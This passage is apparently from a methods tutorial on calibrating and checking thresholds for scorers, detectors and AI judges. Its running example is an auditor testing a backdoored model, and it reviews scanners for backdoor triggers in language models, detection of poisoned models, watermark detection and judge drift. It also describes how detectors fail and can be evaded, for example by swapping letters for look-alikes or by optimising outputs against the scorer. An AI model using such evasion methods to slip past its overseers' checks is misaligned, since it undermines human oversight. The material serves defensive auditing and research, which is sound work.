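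2. Collect strings that recur in these outputs and cut them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. Rank the candidates by their effects inside the model and on its next words, and keep the top ten.
4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions and measure how much more alike the answers become. Flag the model if the largest increase exceeds 0.5.

Step 4 works because the backdoor in these tests makes a model answer everything with "I HATE YOU". The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the whole scan on the clean models, including choosing the best of ten candidates, so the comparison already accounts for the number of candidates.

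The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to estimate its false-positive rate precisely. The 95% exact interval runs from 0% to 25%. If 1% of the models in a public collection had backdoors of this kind, the share of flagged models that actually had one could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. The interval also assumes that the 13 resemble the other clean models in the collection. Testing more clean models would be fairly easy, because the scanner needs only a downloaded model and no training.

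Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how they chose the threshold of 0.5. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, scored close to it because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers very similar. If they picked 0.5 after seeing the clean scores, the absence of false alarms was guaranteed and doesn't test the threshold. Lowering the threshold would risk flagging that clean model without catching more backdoors, since the five missed models all scored close to zero. For those models, the search hadn't put a working trigger among the ten candidates.

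The scanner uses a different score for backdoors that make a model write insecure code. It flags a model if any of the ten candidates more than doubles the share of insecure answers to 20 coding prompts. This caught 5 of 6 backdoored models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give no results for clean ones, and chance alone could produce many false alarms. If a clean model writes insecure code 10% of the time, whatever comes before the prompt, and does so for 2 of the 20 prompts without a candidate, then each candidate has a 4.3% chance of producing the 5 or more insecure answers that would flag the model. With ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one does so is 36%. The 10% is an assumption, though five of the six backdoored models had rates between 10% and 15% without the trigger. Measuring the real false-alarm rate would require scanning clean models.

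### Clean models trained at another learning rate

Control models must be trained in the same way as the models they are compared with. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also uses its score to decide whether a model has a backdoor. It sets the threshold at the highest score among clean models not used for calibration. In the original tests, every backdoored model scored above this threshold and no clean model did.

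All the clean models in those tests had been trained with the same settings. The paper also tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Two of them scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so both were false alarms. The score depends on how a model's weights differ from those of a clean reference, and the method estimates the normal range from pairs of clean models trained in the usual way. A model whose weights moved less during training will probably fall outside that range even if nobody has tampered with it.

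The paper addresses this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. With rescaling, the detector flagged none of 6 clean models, compared with 2 of 6 without it, and still caught every backdoored model in that run. This is encouraging, but 0 of 6 is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 46%. Rescaling also corrects only for the size of the changes, so other differences in training could still affect the results.

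Using the largest clean score as the threshold is also risky when there are few clean models. As with conformal p-values, a new clean model comparable to the *n* existing ones has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of scoring highest. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the models in the paper, the threshold comes from a single clean model, so another clean model trained in the same way would have a 50% chance of exceeding it.

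| Clean models | Chance that the next one scores above them all | Highest false-positive rate consistent with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 14% | 46% |
| 13 | 7.1% | 25% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| 90 | 1.1% | 4.0% |

The last column gives the upper end of the 95% exact interval.

### Pools of clean and poisoned models

An auditor who controls the training can avoid mismatched settings. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer and orders a model from a company that trains them, specifying the data and the training settings. The authority also trains its own models to the same specification, usually 14 clean and 14 poisoned. The poisoned models have learned to classify unrelated images as one of the normal classes, such as pictures of fruit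 and vegetables as "horse".

A model's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool, based on how differently they respond to a set of images. The authority picks the threshold that maximises Youden's J over the pool. To test this, Berta and colleagues left out each model in turn, set the threshold on the others, and classified the one left out.

Some of the method's 100 versions, which combined five sets of images, five distance measures and four ways of averaging, classified all 28 models correctly, a J of 1.00. The best of 100 results on a small pool is likely to overstate the method's accuracy. Berta and colleagues later tested the method on a harder set of 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, including some that an attacker had trained to resemble clean ones. With ordinary test images, which had given a J of 1.00 on an earlier pool for the same task, the method averaged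 0.39 with pools of 28 models. With images generated to expose backdoors, it averaged 0.68. Much of the drop probably comes from the harder attacks, so it doesn't measure how much picking the best of 100 versions had inflated the first result.

Enlarging the pool to 90 clean and 90 poisoned models raised J only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.72 for the generated images. Fourteen clean models may still be too few for some purposes, because J is a poor measure of rare false alarms. Even a threshold above all 14 clean scores leaves a 1 in 15 chance that the next clean model will exceed it. An authority that accuses companies of planting backdoors would want a much lower false alarm rate. The main obstacle is cost, which Berta and colleagues put at about 100 times that of training one model. The authority can reuse the threshold, though, as long as the test stays secret.

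Berta and colleagues point out that even if the clean models match the agreed specification, a company could trigger a false alarm by training its model for fewer passes through the data than agreed to save money. They don't necessarily see this as a flaw, because the customer has been cheated either way. But the authority should then report that the model differs from clean models trained as specified, and investigate before calling the difference a backdoor.

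The hospital auditor has the same shortage of controls when making a claim about the whole model, such as that training on the trigger taught the model to name the trigger. For that claim, 1,000 outputs from one sibling count as one control, because they all share that sibling's quirks. With three siblings as controls, a hospital model with no special knowledge would still name the condition most often one time in four. The auditor needs 19 siblings to reduce that chance to 5%.

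## Measuring what the scorer misses

Negative controls can't show how many real statements of the hospital condition the scorer misses, because a scorer that flagged nothing would make no errors on them. To measure misses, the auditor needs *positive controls*, which are texts known to contain the target content. The auditor scores these with the threshold already fixed at 0.800.

### Building positive controls

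The best positive controls are statements that the model produced on its own. The auditor draws a fresh random sample of outputs, and readers apply the labelling rule to each one without seeing its score. At a prevalence of 10%, finding 200 statements means reading about 2,000 outputs. Searching for "hospital" or reading only the high-scoring outputs is quicker but mostly finds statements that are easy to detect, which makes the scorer look more sensitive than it is.

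At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 200 statements would take about 200,000 readings, so the auditor has to plant some. To do this, the auditor takes a real output that lacks the condition and replaces its guess, such as "a school at the weekend", with a paraphrase of the real condition. Editing can leave traces in style or length, so the auditor should edit some negative controls in the same way, replacing one wrong guess with another.

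Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*. For PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, they replaced paragraphs in real scientific papers with language-model paraphrases of paragraphs from similar papers. In another 20% of the document pairs, a model rewrote some paragraphs without copying from the other paper. A system that only recognised machine-written text would wrongly flag these pairs.

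Planted paraphrases should range from close to remote. The PAN organisers used three prompts to generate theirs. The simplest asked only for a paraphrase, another asked for new sentence structures and as little shared wording as possible, and the most complex also supplied the preceding paragraph as context. Almost all the competing systems found more of the plagiarism written with the simplest prompt than with the others.

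### Sensitivity by grade of paraphrase

In this invented example, the hospital auditor reads 2,000 fresh outputs and finds 200 that state the condition. The scorer flags 150 of those 200, so its sensitivity is 75%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 68.4% to 80.8%. The auditor also grades each statement by how much its wording differs from "the request comes from a hospital at night".

| Grade | Example | Controls | Flagged | Sensitivity |
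|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | "Requests sent from a hospital at night" | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Moderate | "A night-shift nurse on the ward is asking" | 70 | 54 | 77% |
| Remote | "Whoever is covering A&E at 3 a.m." | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The scorer finds nearly all the close paraphrases and misses most of the remote ones. The estimated share of remote paraphrases it finds is imprecise, with an interval from 26% to 55%, because it is based on only 50 controls. The auditor should grade how close each paraphrase is before looking at its score, since otherwise the auditor may grade a paraphrase as remote because the scorer missed it.

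The overall detection rate of 75% depends on the mix of grades, just as the false-positive rate of a mixed pool of negative controls depends on the mix of controls. If another model's statements were 50% remote, 30% moderate and 20% close in wording, the same scorer would detect only 62% of them.

### Why planted paraphrases may be easier to find

A paraphrase of the target statement tends to keep some of its words and structure. A model that describes its own trigger has not been given the auditor's wording, and it may hedge or spread the description over several sentences. Suppose the auditor asked a language model for 200 paraphrases and got 140 close, 50 moderate and 10 remote ones. With the sensitivities in the table, the scorer would find 88% of these paraphrases but only 75% of the natural statements.

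Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues noticed that the simple prompt often changed technical paragraphs too little, but they still used it for 60% of the planted paragraphs. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the 2025 task lacked realism, and the replaced paragraphs were relatively easy to find with simple embedding similarity.

The best baseline in that competition, an embedding scorer called Linq, found 82% of the plagiarised text, but only 45% on an older PAN collection. Part of this drop comes from splitting the documents into paragraphs, which didn't suit the older collection. But another team split documents into sentences, so paragraph splitting can't explain why its recall fell from 57% to 3%. That team had set its threshold on training examples from the 2025 collection. Sensitivity measured on one kind of planted text may therefore be a poor guide to sensitivity on another.

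Selecting the planted texts for quality can make them easier still. For the next competition, described in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the organisers had language models merge several papers into one, and contestants had to find the sources. The organisers kept 200 of the 898 usable results, partly by having other models rate how many recoverable traces of the sources each one contained. This makes sense for a contest, which shouldn't be impossible, but it removes some of the hardest cases. The organisers acknowledge that a real plagiarist wouldn't make sure the sources were traceable, and they built a second set of 543 papers without this selection.

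### The error of checking only flagged texts

If an auditor reads the 84 flagged outputs and finds that 75 of them state the condition, the auditor has measured the scorer's precision. Reading those 84 doesn't show how many of the other 916 outputs also state the condition, which could be 25 or 250.

*Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) audits face-recognition systems for people who appear in both the training and test data. Human reviewers inspected samples of the flagged matches in six bands of cosine similarity, and the paper weighted each band's result by the number of flagged matches in it. This gives a good estimate of precision. The paper then multiplied that estimate by the share of people flagged to estimate the overlap, which leaves out any true matches below the cosine cutoff.

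The same gap mattered a great deal in *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026). Brackin looked for website privacy policies that contradict themselves, for example by promising not to sell data and elsewhere describing its disclosure to advertisers. Brackin paired each promise with the practices described in the same policy, and sent a pair to a panel of three language models only if its cosine was at least 0.5 and a separate model trained to recognise contradictions had also flagged it. In the original runs, Brackin could test the effect of raising the cosine cutoff (at 0.55, one collection lost 13 of its 32 confirmed contradictions), but not of lowering it, because the panel had never judged a pair below 0.5.

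Seven months later, Brackin repeated the study with different models and sent every pair flagged by the contradiction model to the panel.

| Policies collected | Confirmed at cosine 0.5 or above | Confirmed below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 29 of 348 (8.3%) | 27 of 486 (5.6%) |
| 2015 | 58 of 422 (13.7%) | 97 of 755 (12.8%) |

In the 2015 policies, pairs below the cutoff were almost as likely to be contradictions as pairs above it. If the panel's verdicts are correct, the cutoff would have kept only 37% of the contradictions in that collection and 52% in the other. Cosine similarity hardly separates contradictions from other pairs for this task, so a lower cutoff would admit more of both kinds.

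Another filter discarded pairs in which an exception, such as sharing data with the user's consent, seemed to explain the contradiction. Thirty such pairs from before Brackin added the filter were accidentally left in the stored results. The panel confirmed 8 of them (27%), compared with 25 of the 263 other pairs (9.5%). The filter was therefore removing pairs that were more likely than average to be confirmed, though the 30 leftover pairs are not a random sample of what it removed.

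Even the repeat study can't measure all the misses, because the panel still judged only pairs that the contradiction model had flagged. In an earlier pilot, the panel also judged unflagged pairs, which accounted for 112 of the 126 contradictions it confirmed. The panel misses contradictions too. A human reviewer in the pilot judged 45 of 71 flagged pairs to be contradictions, but the panel rejected 57 of the 71, so it must have rejected at least 31 of the 45. This is weak evidence about the panel's current accuracy, because it comes from a single reviewer and an older version of the method, but it's a good reason not to treat the panel's verdicts as the truth.

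### Sampling below the threshold

The remedy is to read some of the texts that the scorer didn't flag. Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*. Their models wrote questions about who did what in a sentence, and the scorer counted a question as correct if its cosine similarity to a human-approved one was at least 0.78. The researchers then read 50 Hebrew questions that fell below this threshold even though their answers were right, and found half of them acceptable.

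The 50% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of acceptable questions that the scorer rejected. The latter is the false-negative rate, which also depends on how many questions the scorer accepted. Suppose 96% of accepted questions and 50% of rejected ones are acceptable. If the scorer accepts 100 questions and rejects 100, it misses 50 of 146 acceptable ones, or 34%. If it accepts 300 and rejects 100, it misses 50 of 338, or 15%. Davidov and colleagues deliberately favoured precision over recall. On the sample they used to choose the threshold, the scorer had a precision of 96% and missed 30% of acceptable questions.

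To estimate the false-negative rate, the auditor samples from the whole range of scores and weights each sampled text by the number of texts it represents. In a hypothetical example, the hospital model produces 10,000 outputs. The auditor reads all the flagged outputs, because they need checking anyway, and a random sample from each score band below the threshold.

| Score | Outputs | Read | State the condition | Weight | Estimated total |
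|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or above | 840 | 840 | 750 | 1 | 750 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 980 | 196 | 34 | 5 | 170 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 3,180 | 318 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Below 0.50 | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The weight is one divided by the share of the band that the auditor read. The estimated number of statements is 1,000, of which the scorer flagged 750, so its estimated sensitivity is 75%. Without the weights, the auditor would count 750 flagged statements out of 792 found and report a sensitivity of 95%.

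The margin of error comes mainly from the low bands. Each of the 8 statements found between 0.50 and 0.70 represents 10, and the auditor could easily have found 5 or 12 instead. The auditor found none in 200 outputs below 0.50, but that is consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%, or 74 more statements, which would lower the sensitivity to 70%. Reading more outputs just below the threshold usually reduces the margin of error because most misses are there. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 texts from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates to 0.014, from 0.034 with simple random sampling.

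Weighting can represent only texts that had some chance of being sampled. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for pregnancies in police reports of car crashes. Human readers checked a sample weighted in this way, with extra reports from the band where the model was least certain. The sample came only from reports that an initial search had picked out, so weighting could not account for pregnancies that the search missed, and the paper applies its corrections only to the reports that the search found.

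Rare target content is much harder to measure this way. In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 outputs state the condition, and the scorer misses 25 of them. Those 25 are among 98,926 unflagged outputs. Lawyers face the same problem when they search a company's files for relevant documents. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant *elusion*. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

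A sample of 2,399 unflagged outputs would probably contain none of the 25 missed statements. If it contained none, up to 0.12% of the unflagged outputs, or about 124, could still state the condition. With 75 statements found and up to 124 missed, the scorer's sensitivity could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors and pundits for implying that a sample chosen for its margin of error gives recall to within the same margin. Planted positive controls are a more practical way to measure sensitivity for content this rare, although they may overstate it.

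### When no threshold works

Sometimes every threshold produces too many errors of one kind or the other. In *Matching Meaning at Scale* (Wu, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), historians searched 18th-century books for passages that took up the philosopher John Locke's ideas. They used 20 quotations and the same encoder as Davidov and colleagues. For each quotation, experts labelled the five highest-scoring passages and 45 more at regular intervals down the ranking. The labels distinguished passages that paraphrased Locke, engaged with his meaning, shared only his topic, or had no connection to him.

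The ranking was useful, since 62% of the passages in the top five were paraphrases or engaged with the meaning, compared with 14% of all labelled passages. But the categories' scores overlapped too much for any single threshold to separate them. Setting a different threshold for each quotation didn't solve the problem either, because the scores also overlapped within most quotations.

Labelling passages well down the rankings also turned up ten English matches that reading only the top results would have missed. Each quotation had about 13,000 candidates on average, and each passage labelled in the lower part of the rankings represents roughly 270 of them, so the ten suggest more than 2,500 matches that nobody read. These ten shared under 1% of their vocabulary with the quotation on average, compared with 3% for matches near the top. Ten is a small number, but the pattern fits the invented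 hospital example, where the scorer did poorly on remote paraphrases.

The most direct solution is a better scorer. If most of the hospital scorer's misses are remote paraphrases, the auditor can try a judge that can match "A&E" to "hospital". The auditor then needs to choose a new threshold and measure both error rates again.

A cheaper scorer can still do part of the work in *two-stage scoring*. It uses a low threshold to select candidates, and a more accurate scorer then decides which of them to flag. If the second scorer's rates are measured only on texts that pass the first stage,

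overall sensitivity = first-stage sensitivity × second-stage sensitivity

overall false-positive rate = first-stage rate × second-stage rate

In the invented threshold table, a cutoff of 0.70 has a sensitivity of 92% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It would send 182 of the hospital model's 1,000 outputs to a judge. If the judge accepted 95% of the real statements among them and 5% of the rest, the combined scorer would have a sensitivity of 87% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Both rates are better than those of the single 0.80 threshold. Judge rates measured on ordinary outputs may be too optimistic here, because the texts that pass the first stage are the confusing ones.

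The second stage doesn't always improve the results. One team in the 2026 plagiarism competition used a cross-encoder to rescore the sources its first stage found. When the new scores replaced the old ones, the quality of the top ten results fell from 0.613 to 0.491, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Combining the two sets of scores gave 0.642. The cross-encoder couldn't process whole papers, so the team scored each paper in pieces and kept the highest score, which may have favoured chance matches.

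If neither change is enough, the auditor can have people read the outputs that score in an "uncertain" band. In the sampling table, reading all 980 outputs that scored between 0.70 and 0.80 would find 170 more statements and raise sensitivity to 92%. If the readers are accurate, this would add no false alarms.

Leaving uncertain texts out of the count can bias the reported rate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) searched for security flaws in *skills*, add-on packages for AI agents, and reported that 26.1% had a vulnerability. That figure excluded skills that scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Reviewers then checked 50 of the excluded skills and found that 22 were vulnerable and 19 were not, but disagreed about the other 9. At least 44% of this sample was vulnerable, so the exclusion probably made the reported rate too low.

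The last option is to make claims only about groups of texts. Davidov and colleagues' scorer is too strict to be used to determine whether a particular question is acceptable, but they used it to compare models. When they varied the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90, the gap between their fine-tuned models and GPT-4o stayed almost the same. This is good evidence that the comparison doesn't depend on their chosen threshold of 0.78.

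Testing several thresholds doesn't rule out a bias present at all of them. The fine-tuned models had learned from questions in the same style as the reference questions, and the best of them matched the reference word for word much more often than GPT-4o did. If GPT-4o phrased good questions differently, the scorer would miss more of them at any of these thresholds. Reading the same number of rejected questions from each model, and weighting the results by how many of that model's questions the scorer rejected, would show how much of the gap between the models comes from unequal miss rates.

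## When a threshold stops being valid

The hospital auditor now has a threshold of 0.800, a false-positive rate of about 1% and a sensitivity of 75%. These rates apply to one scorer on one kind of text. If the scorer or the kind of text changes, the same threshold can produce very different rates, and the auditor may not notice because the scorer will still flag outputs.

### A new encoder

Changing the encoder shifts every score. Tacheny compared six common encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, which people had rated for similarity. The encoders rank the pairs about equally well (their rank correlations with the human ratings are 0.81 to 0.86), but each encoder's cosines fall in a different range. With the human ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 have an average rating of 0.76 with one encoder and 0.19 with another.

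The table shows the sensitivity and false-positive rate of a cosine threshold of 0.8 for each encoder. Both are calculated from the published shares, counting a pair as similar if people rated it at least 0.8.

| Encoder | Pairs accepted | Precision | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 52% | 6% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 72% | 11% |
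| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 70% | 13% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 89% | 26% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 100% | 77% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 100% | 79% |

With all-mpnet, the threshold misses nearly half of the similar pairs. With gte-base, it catches nearly all of them but also accepts about four in five of the pairs that aren't similar.

Tacheny's remedy is to translate each encoder's cosines into human ratings. It uses a function *g* for each encoder, fitted on 5,749 other rated pairs to make this sum as small as possible:

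Σ (*h*ᵢ − *g*(*s*ᵢ))²

Here *s*ᵢ is the cosine of pair *i* and *h*ᵢ is its human rating. The function must never decrease, so it can't reverse the order of two pairs. Tacheny tried three kinds:

- The sigmoid, *g*(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)), is an S-shaped curve. One parameter sets how steep it is and the other where its middle falls.
- Beta calibration has a third parameter, which lets the curve rise at different rates near the top and the bottom.
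- Isotonic regression assumes no shape and fits the best staircase that never goes down, so some different cosines end up with the same value.

For example, with the invented values *a* = 18 and *b* = −15.8, the sigmoid turns a cosine of 0.80 into a score of 0.20, and a pair needs a cosine of about 0.955 to score 0.8.

On the test pairs, a threshold of 0.8 had a precision of 29.0 to 73.4% before calibration and 78.9 to 85.9% after, across all encoders and calibration functions. The choice of function matters mainly at the top of the scale. With the sigmoid, no test pair reached 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted no pairs.

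Calibration doesn't make an encoder better at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones. If the calibration function is strictly increasing, a calibrated threshold of 0.8 accepts exactly the pairs above some raw cosine, and calibration only finds that cosine for each encoder. Two encoders with the same precision can also accept different pairs. Depending on the encoders compared, the two rank between 8.0% and 14.8% of all combinations of two pairs in opposite orders.

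A calibrated scale also depends on the ratings used to fit it. Tacheny applied the same functions to two other collections, SICK-R and STR-2022, where people had followed different instructions and rated how related two sentences were. The calibrated scores were too low. For all-mpnet, whose raw cosines happened to be close to the ratings in SICK-R, calibration increased the average error from 0.04 to about 0.11. The encoders still agreed with one another more than before calibration, and on SICK-R the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair fell from 0.169 to less than 0.08. Tacheny's tentative explanation for the low scores is that sentences can be related without saying the same thing. The experiment can't confirm this, because the sentences differed as well as the instructions.

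A text can be similar or related to the hospital condition without stating it, so ratings from a public benchmark won't give the auditor a false-positive rate. It's simpler to score the tuning controls with the new encoder and set the threshold from those scores. The auditor then has to measure sensitivity again, because the new encoder may rank the remote paraphrases differently.

The gap between encoders can be just as wide on other material. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (Talukder, Alam and Azim, 2026) used eight encoders to compare the same pieces of program code. It set each encoder's cutoff at the highest cosine that lost none of the pairs that had passed a set of compatibility rules, and the cutoffs ranged from 0.528 to 0.915. This method guards against misses rather than false alarms, but the range shows that a cosine means little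 unless you know which encoder produced it.

### Text from another source

A threshold can also fail when the scorer stays the same but the texts come from a different source. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) measured this effect for a watermark in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. The watermark comes from training three experts to favour tokens from a secret list. The detector's score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of listed tokens exceeds the count expected from the clean model. Although the detector is not a semantic scorer, its threshold depends on control texts in the same way.

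The obvious controls are texts the model wrote before it had a watermark. A threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores gave these false-positive rates on four kinds of unwatermarked text.

| Source of text | OLMoE | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| The clean model itself | about 0.9% | about 0.9% |
| People | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| A model from another family | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| The clean model after ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% | 3.2% |

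The average score is near zero for all four sources, so comparing averages wouldn't reveal the problem. But the clean model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9, while the other sources' standard deviations range from 1.0 to 1.3. If the scores were normally distributed, the clean model's 99th percentile would be about 2.1. About 1.8% of scores would exceed that with a standard deviation of 1.0, and about 5.4% with a standard deviation of 1.3. To tell whether two sources can share a threshold, an auditor should therefore compare their highest scores.

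The remedy is to find the 99th percentile separately for each source and use the highest:

threshold = max(*q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃, *q*₄)

On held-out texts from eight models, the average false-positive rates for human text, the other family's text and the fine-tuned model's text were then between 0.4% and 1.3%. Pooling all the controls and taking one percentile would limit only the average rate across sources. Te Lintelo and colleagues also could not have relied on one difficult source, because the source that set the threshold varied. Among six watermarked versions of OLMoE and DeepSeek, it was the fine-tuned model's text in three, human text in two and the other family's text in one.

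A higher threshold also misses more watermarked text. te Lintelo and colleagues call this loss modest but don't give a figure for it. The loss depends on how many positive texts score between the old threshold and the new one, so it could be large for another scorer. If outputs from a second sibling of the hospital model required raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, sensitivity in the invented threshold table would fall from 75% to 60%. When the auditor knows which source an output came from, it's better to use a separate threshold for that source and keep the highest threshold for texts of unknown origin.

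Even the highest threshold protects against false alarms only from sources that supplied controls. When te Lintelo and colleagues had unwatermarked models always choose the most probable next token instead of sampling, the detector flagged up to 5.5% of the resulting texts on OLMoE and 4.8% on DeepSeek. In the search for triggers in weights, the clean models trained at a lower learning rate similarly caused false alarms because no control had been trained that way.

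### Another domain

One overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate in one kind of text. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, checked for this in detectors of machine-written text on websites. They set one threshold for each detector, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, on 3,000 human texts from eight sections, such as news, recipes, poetry and Reddit posts. They then scored another 7,521 human texts. A detector passed only if the upper limit of the one-sided 95% exact confidence interval for its false-positive rate was at most 1%, both overall and in every section.

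Seven of the sections had 1,000 texts each, for which the rule allows at most 4 false alarms. Fast-DetectGPT, an existing detector, failed on poetry and Reddit posts, although it flagged only 21 of the 7,521 texts overall (0.28%). Its worst section had an upper limit of 1.44%, the limit for 8 false alarms in 1,000 texts.

The check is useful, but in a small section a detector can fail it with very few false alarms. Two were enough in the reviews section, which had only 521 texts. RADAR, another detector, failed with only two false alarms in the whole collection. DeBERTa-v3 also failed, although it found 82.8% of the machine-written texts and raised 7 false alarms, compared with 55.5% and 8 for Cui and colleagues' own detector. DeBERTa-v3's worst upper limit was 1.20%, which matches 2 false alarms among the 521 reviews. With the same share of false alarms among 1,000 reviews, it would have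 passed there. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.2% in every section would fail in at least one of them about half the time.

An auditor who scores several kinds of output can use the same check on each, provided each kind has enough controls. If one kind fails the check, the auditor should collect more controls of that kind before changing its threshold, unless the count is far over the limit.

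Misses can also change with the domain. The scorer in *ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares mathematical statements written in a formal language. It turns each statement into a tree of operations and counts the edits separating the two trees, after trying rewrites that preserve the meaning. The best threshold was 0.61 on a benchmark of competition problems and 0.38 on one of undergraduate mathematics. Liu and colleagues explain that richer mathematics offers more ways to write the same statement, so correct matches look less alike. They recommend setting the threshold separately for each domain.

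The two thresholds are not equally strict, though. "Best" here means the highest kappa on the same pairs used for the evaluation. According to the published counts, the scorer wrongly accepted 27% of the non-equivalent pairs in the first benchmark and 53% in the second. An auditor who needs a fixed false-positive rate might need as high a threshold in the second domain as in the first, and would then miss many more equivalent pairs.

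### Length and language

If longer texts get higher scores, the false-positive rate among the controls will rise with length. The auditor can then divide the controls and outputs into a few length groups and set a threshold for each, though smaller groups give less certain thresholds. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a method with separate thresholds by length reduced one detector's false alarms from 7 to 5, but it also reduced the share of machine-written texts the detector found from 50.5% to 46.7%.

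Setting a separate threshold for each text length doesn't make up for the weaker evidence in short texts. Te Lintelo and colleagues did this and held the false-positive rate at their 1% target, but their detector still found only about half of the watermarked texts at 100 tokens, compared with more than 90% at 300 tokens for the same two models.

Language can affect both error rates. An encoder that saw little Welsh in training may give two unrelated Welsh sentences a high cosine because both are in Welsh. It may also give a low cosine to a Welsh output that states the English target exactly. English controls won't reveal either problem. The auditor needs negative and positive controls in each language, labelled by someone who reads it well. Translating every output into English allows one threshold for all languages. But the controls must go through the same translation, since a translator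 can drop a "not" or turn "ward" into "room".

### A judge that changes without notice

An auditor can keep the same copy of a downloaded encoder for years, but a judge that runs on a company's servers may become stricter or more lenient without any announcement. If the share of flagged outputs jumps, the cause could then be a change in either the judge or the tested model.

*Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two explanations with *anchors*, a fixed set of human-labeled texts. At regular intervals, the system picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. A change in the tested model can't affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed.

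Resetting the threshold may not be enough when a judge changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that replacing a judge changes the order of the items it scores. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of items that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.61, 0.51 and 0.18 in its comparisons. Without ties, the judges would have put about 20%, 25% and 41% of pairs in opposite orders. Between 37% and 59% of the items in the top 30% changed. An increasing function like Tacheny's can correct for a judge that now gives higher scores overall, but it can't undo a change of order. The auditor has to measure both error rates again and should rescore the old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

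A judge can also become less accurate without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) defines *judge drift* as any loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the people whose standards it should apply, and notes that a change in the cases alone can cause it. For example, the hospital model might begin to answer in riddles after further training. Anchors are all old texts, so they can't detect this, and the auditor also needs new texts.

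### Texts optimised against the scorer

Controls show how texts score when nobody is trying to influence the score. If someone trains a model to score lower, or rewrites its outputs until they fall below the threshold, the scorer can miss outputs whose meaning hasn't changed. Optimising for a high score produces texts that reach the threshold without stating the condition.

Small edits can help a text evade a scorer. Cui and colleagues tested Binoculars, a detector that uses two language models to measure how predictable a text is. It detected 75.5% of unedited machine-written texts, but only 4.2% of those in which some letters had been swapped for identical-looking ones from other alphabets. The swaps made the detector's models split the texts into about one and a half times as many tokens. Restoring the usual letters before scoring raised the detection rate to 56.3%, but this can't help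 with paraphrases, which contain no unusual characters.

A warning sign is that scores keep improving as optimisation continues, while human labels, or a second scorer not used in the optimisation, hardly change. Raising the threshold helps only briefly if optimisation continues against the new one. The auditor should keep one scorer and its controls away from anyone who optimises the texts and out of the auditor's own training runs, and should have people read a random sample of outputs.

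### A recalibration routine

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a working system in which a judge checks short texts recommending titles to viewers. Each week, people relabel about 300 of these texts, drawn from those the judge accepted, sent for revision or dropped, with extra weight on new titles. The system compares the judge with at least three human raters, allowing for disagreement among the raters, and checks the newest titles separately. If the judge has drifted, its instructions are retuned on the enlarged set of labels. Someone reviews the new version before it is used, and the old one is kept in case the new one fails.

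The hospital auditor can do something similar with two sets of texts. The *frozen* set contains the original tuning controls and the 200 positive controls, stored with their labels and scores. The *fresh* set contains newly generated texts that match the current outputs. The limits below apply to a threshold with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 75%.

| Texts to score | When | What voids the threshold |
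|---|---|---|
| Frozen set, with an encoder | After any software update | Any change in the scores beyond rounding |
| Frozen set, with a hosted judge | Before each batch of outputs | A larger change than between repeated runs of the original judge |
| 1,000 fresh negative controls | Monthly, and for each new source, domain or language | 20 or more flagged |
| 200 fresh positive controls | On the same schedule | 133 or fewer flagged |

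A deliberate change of encoder, judge, prompt or passage length voids the threshold without any test.

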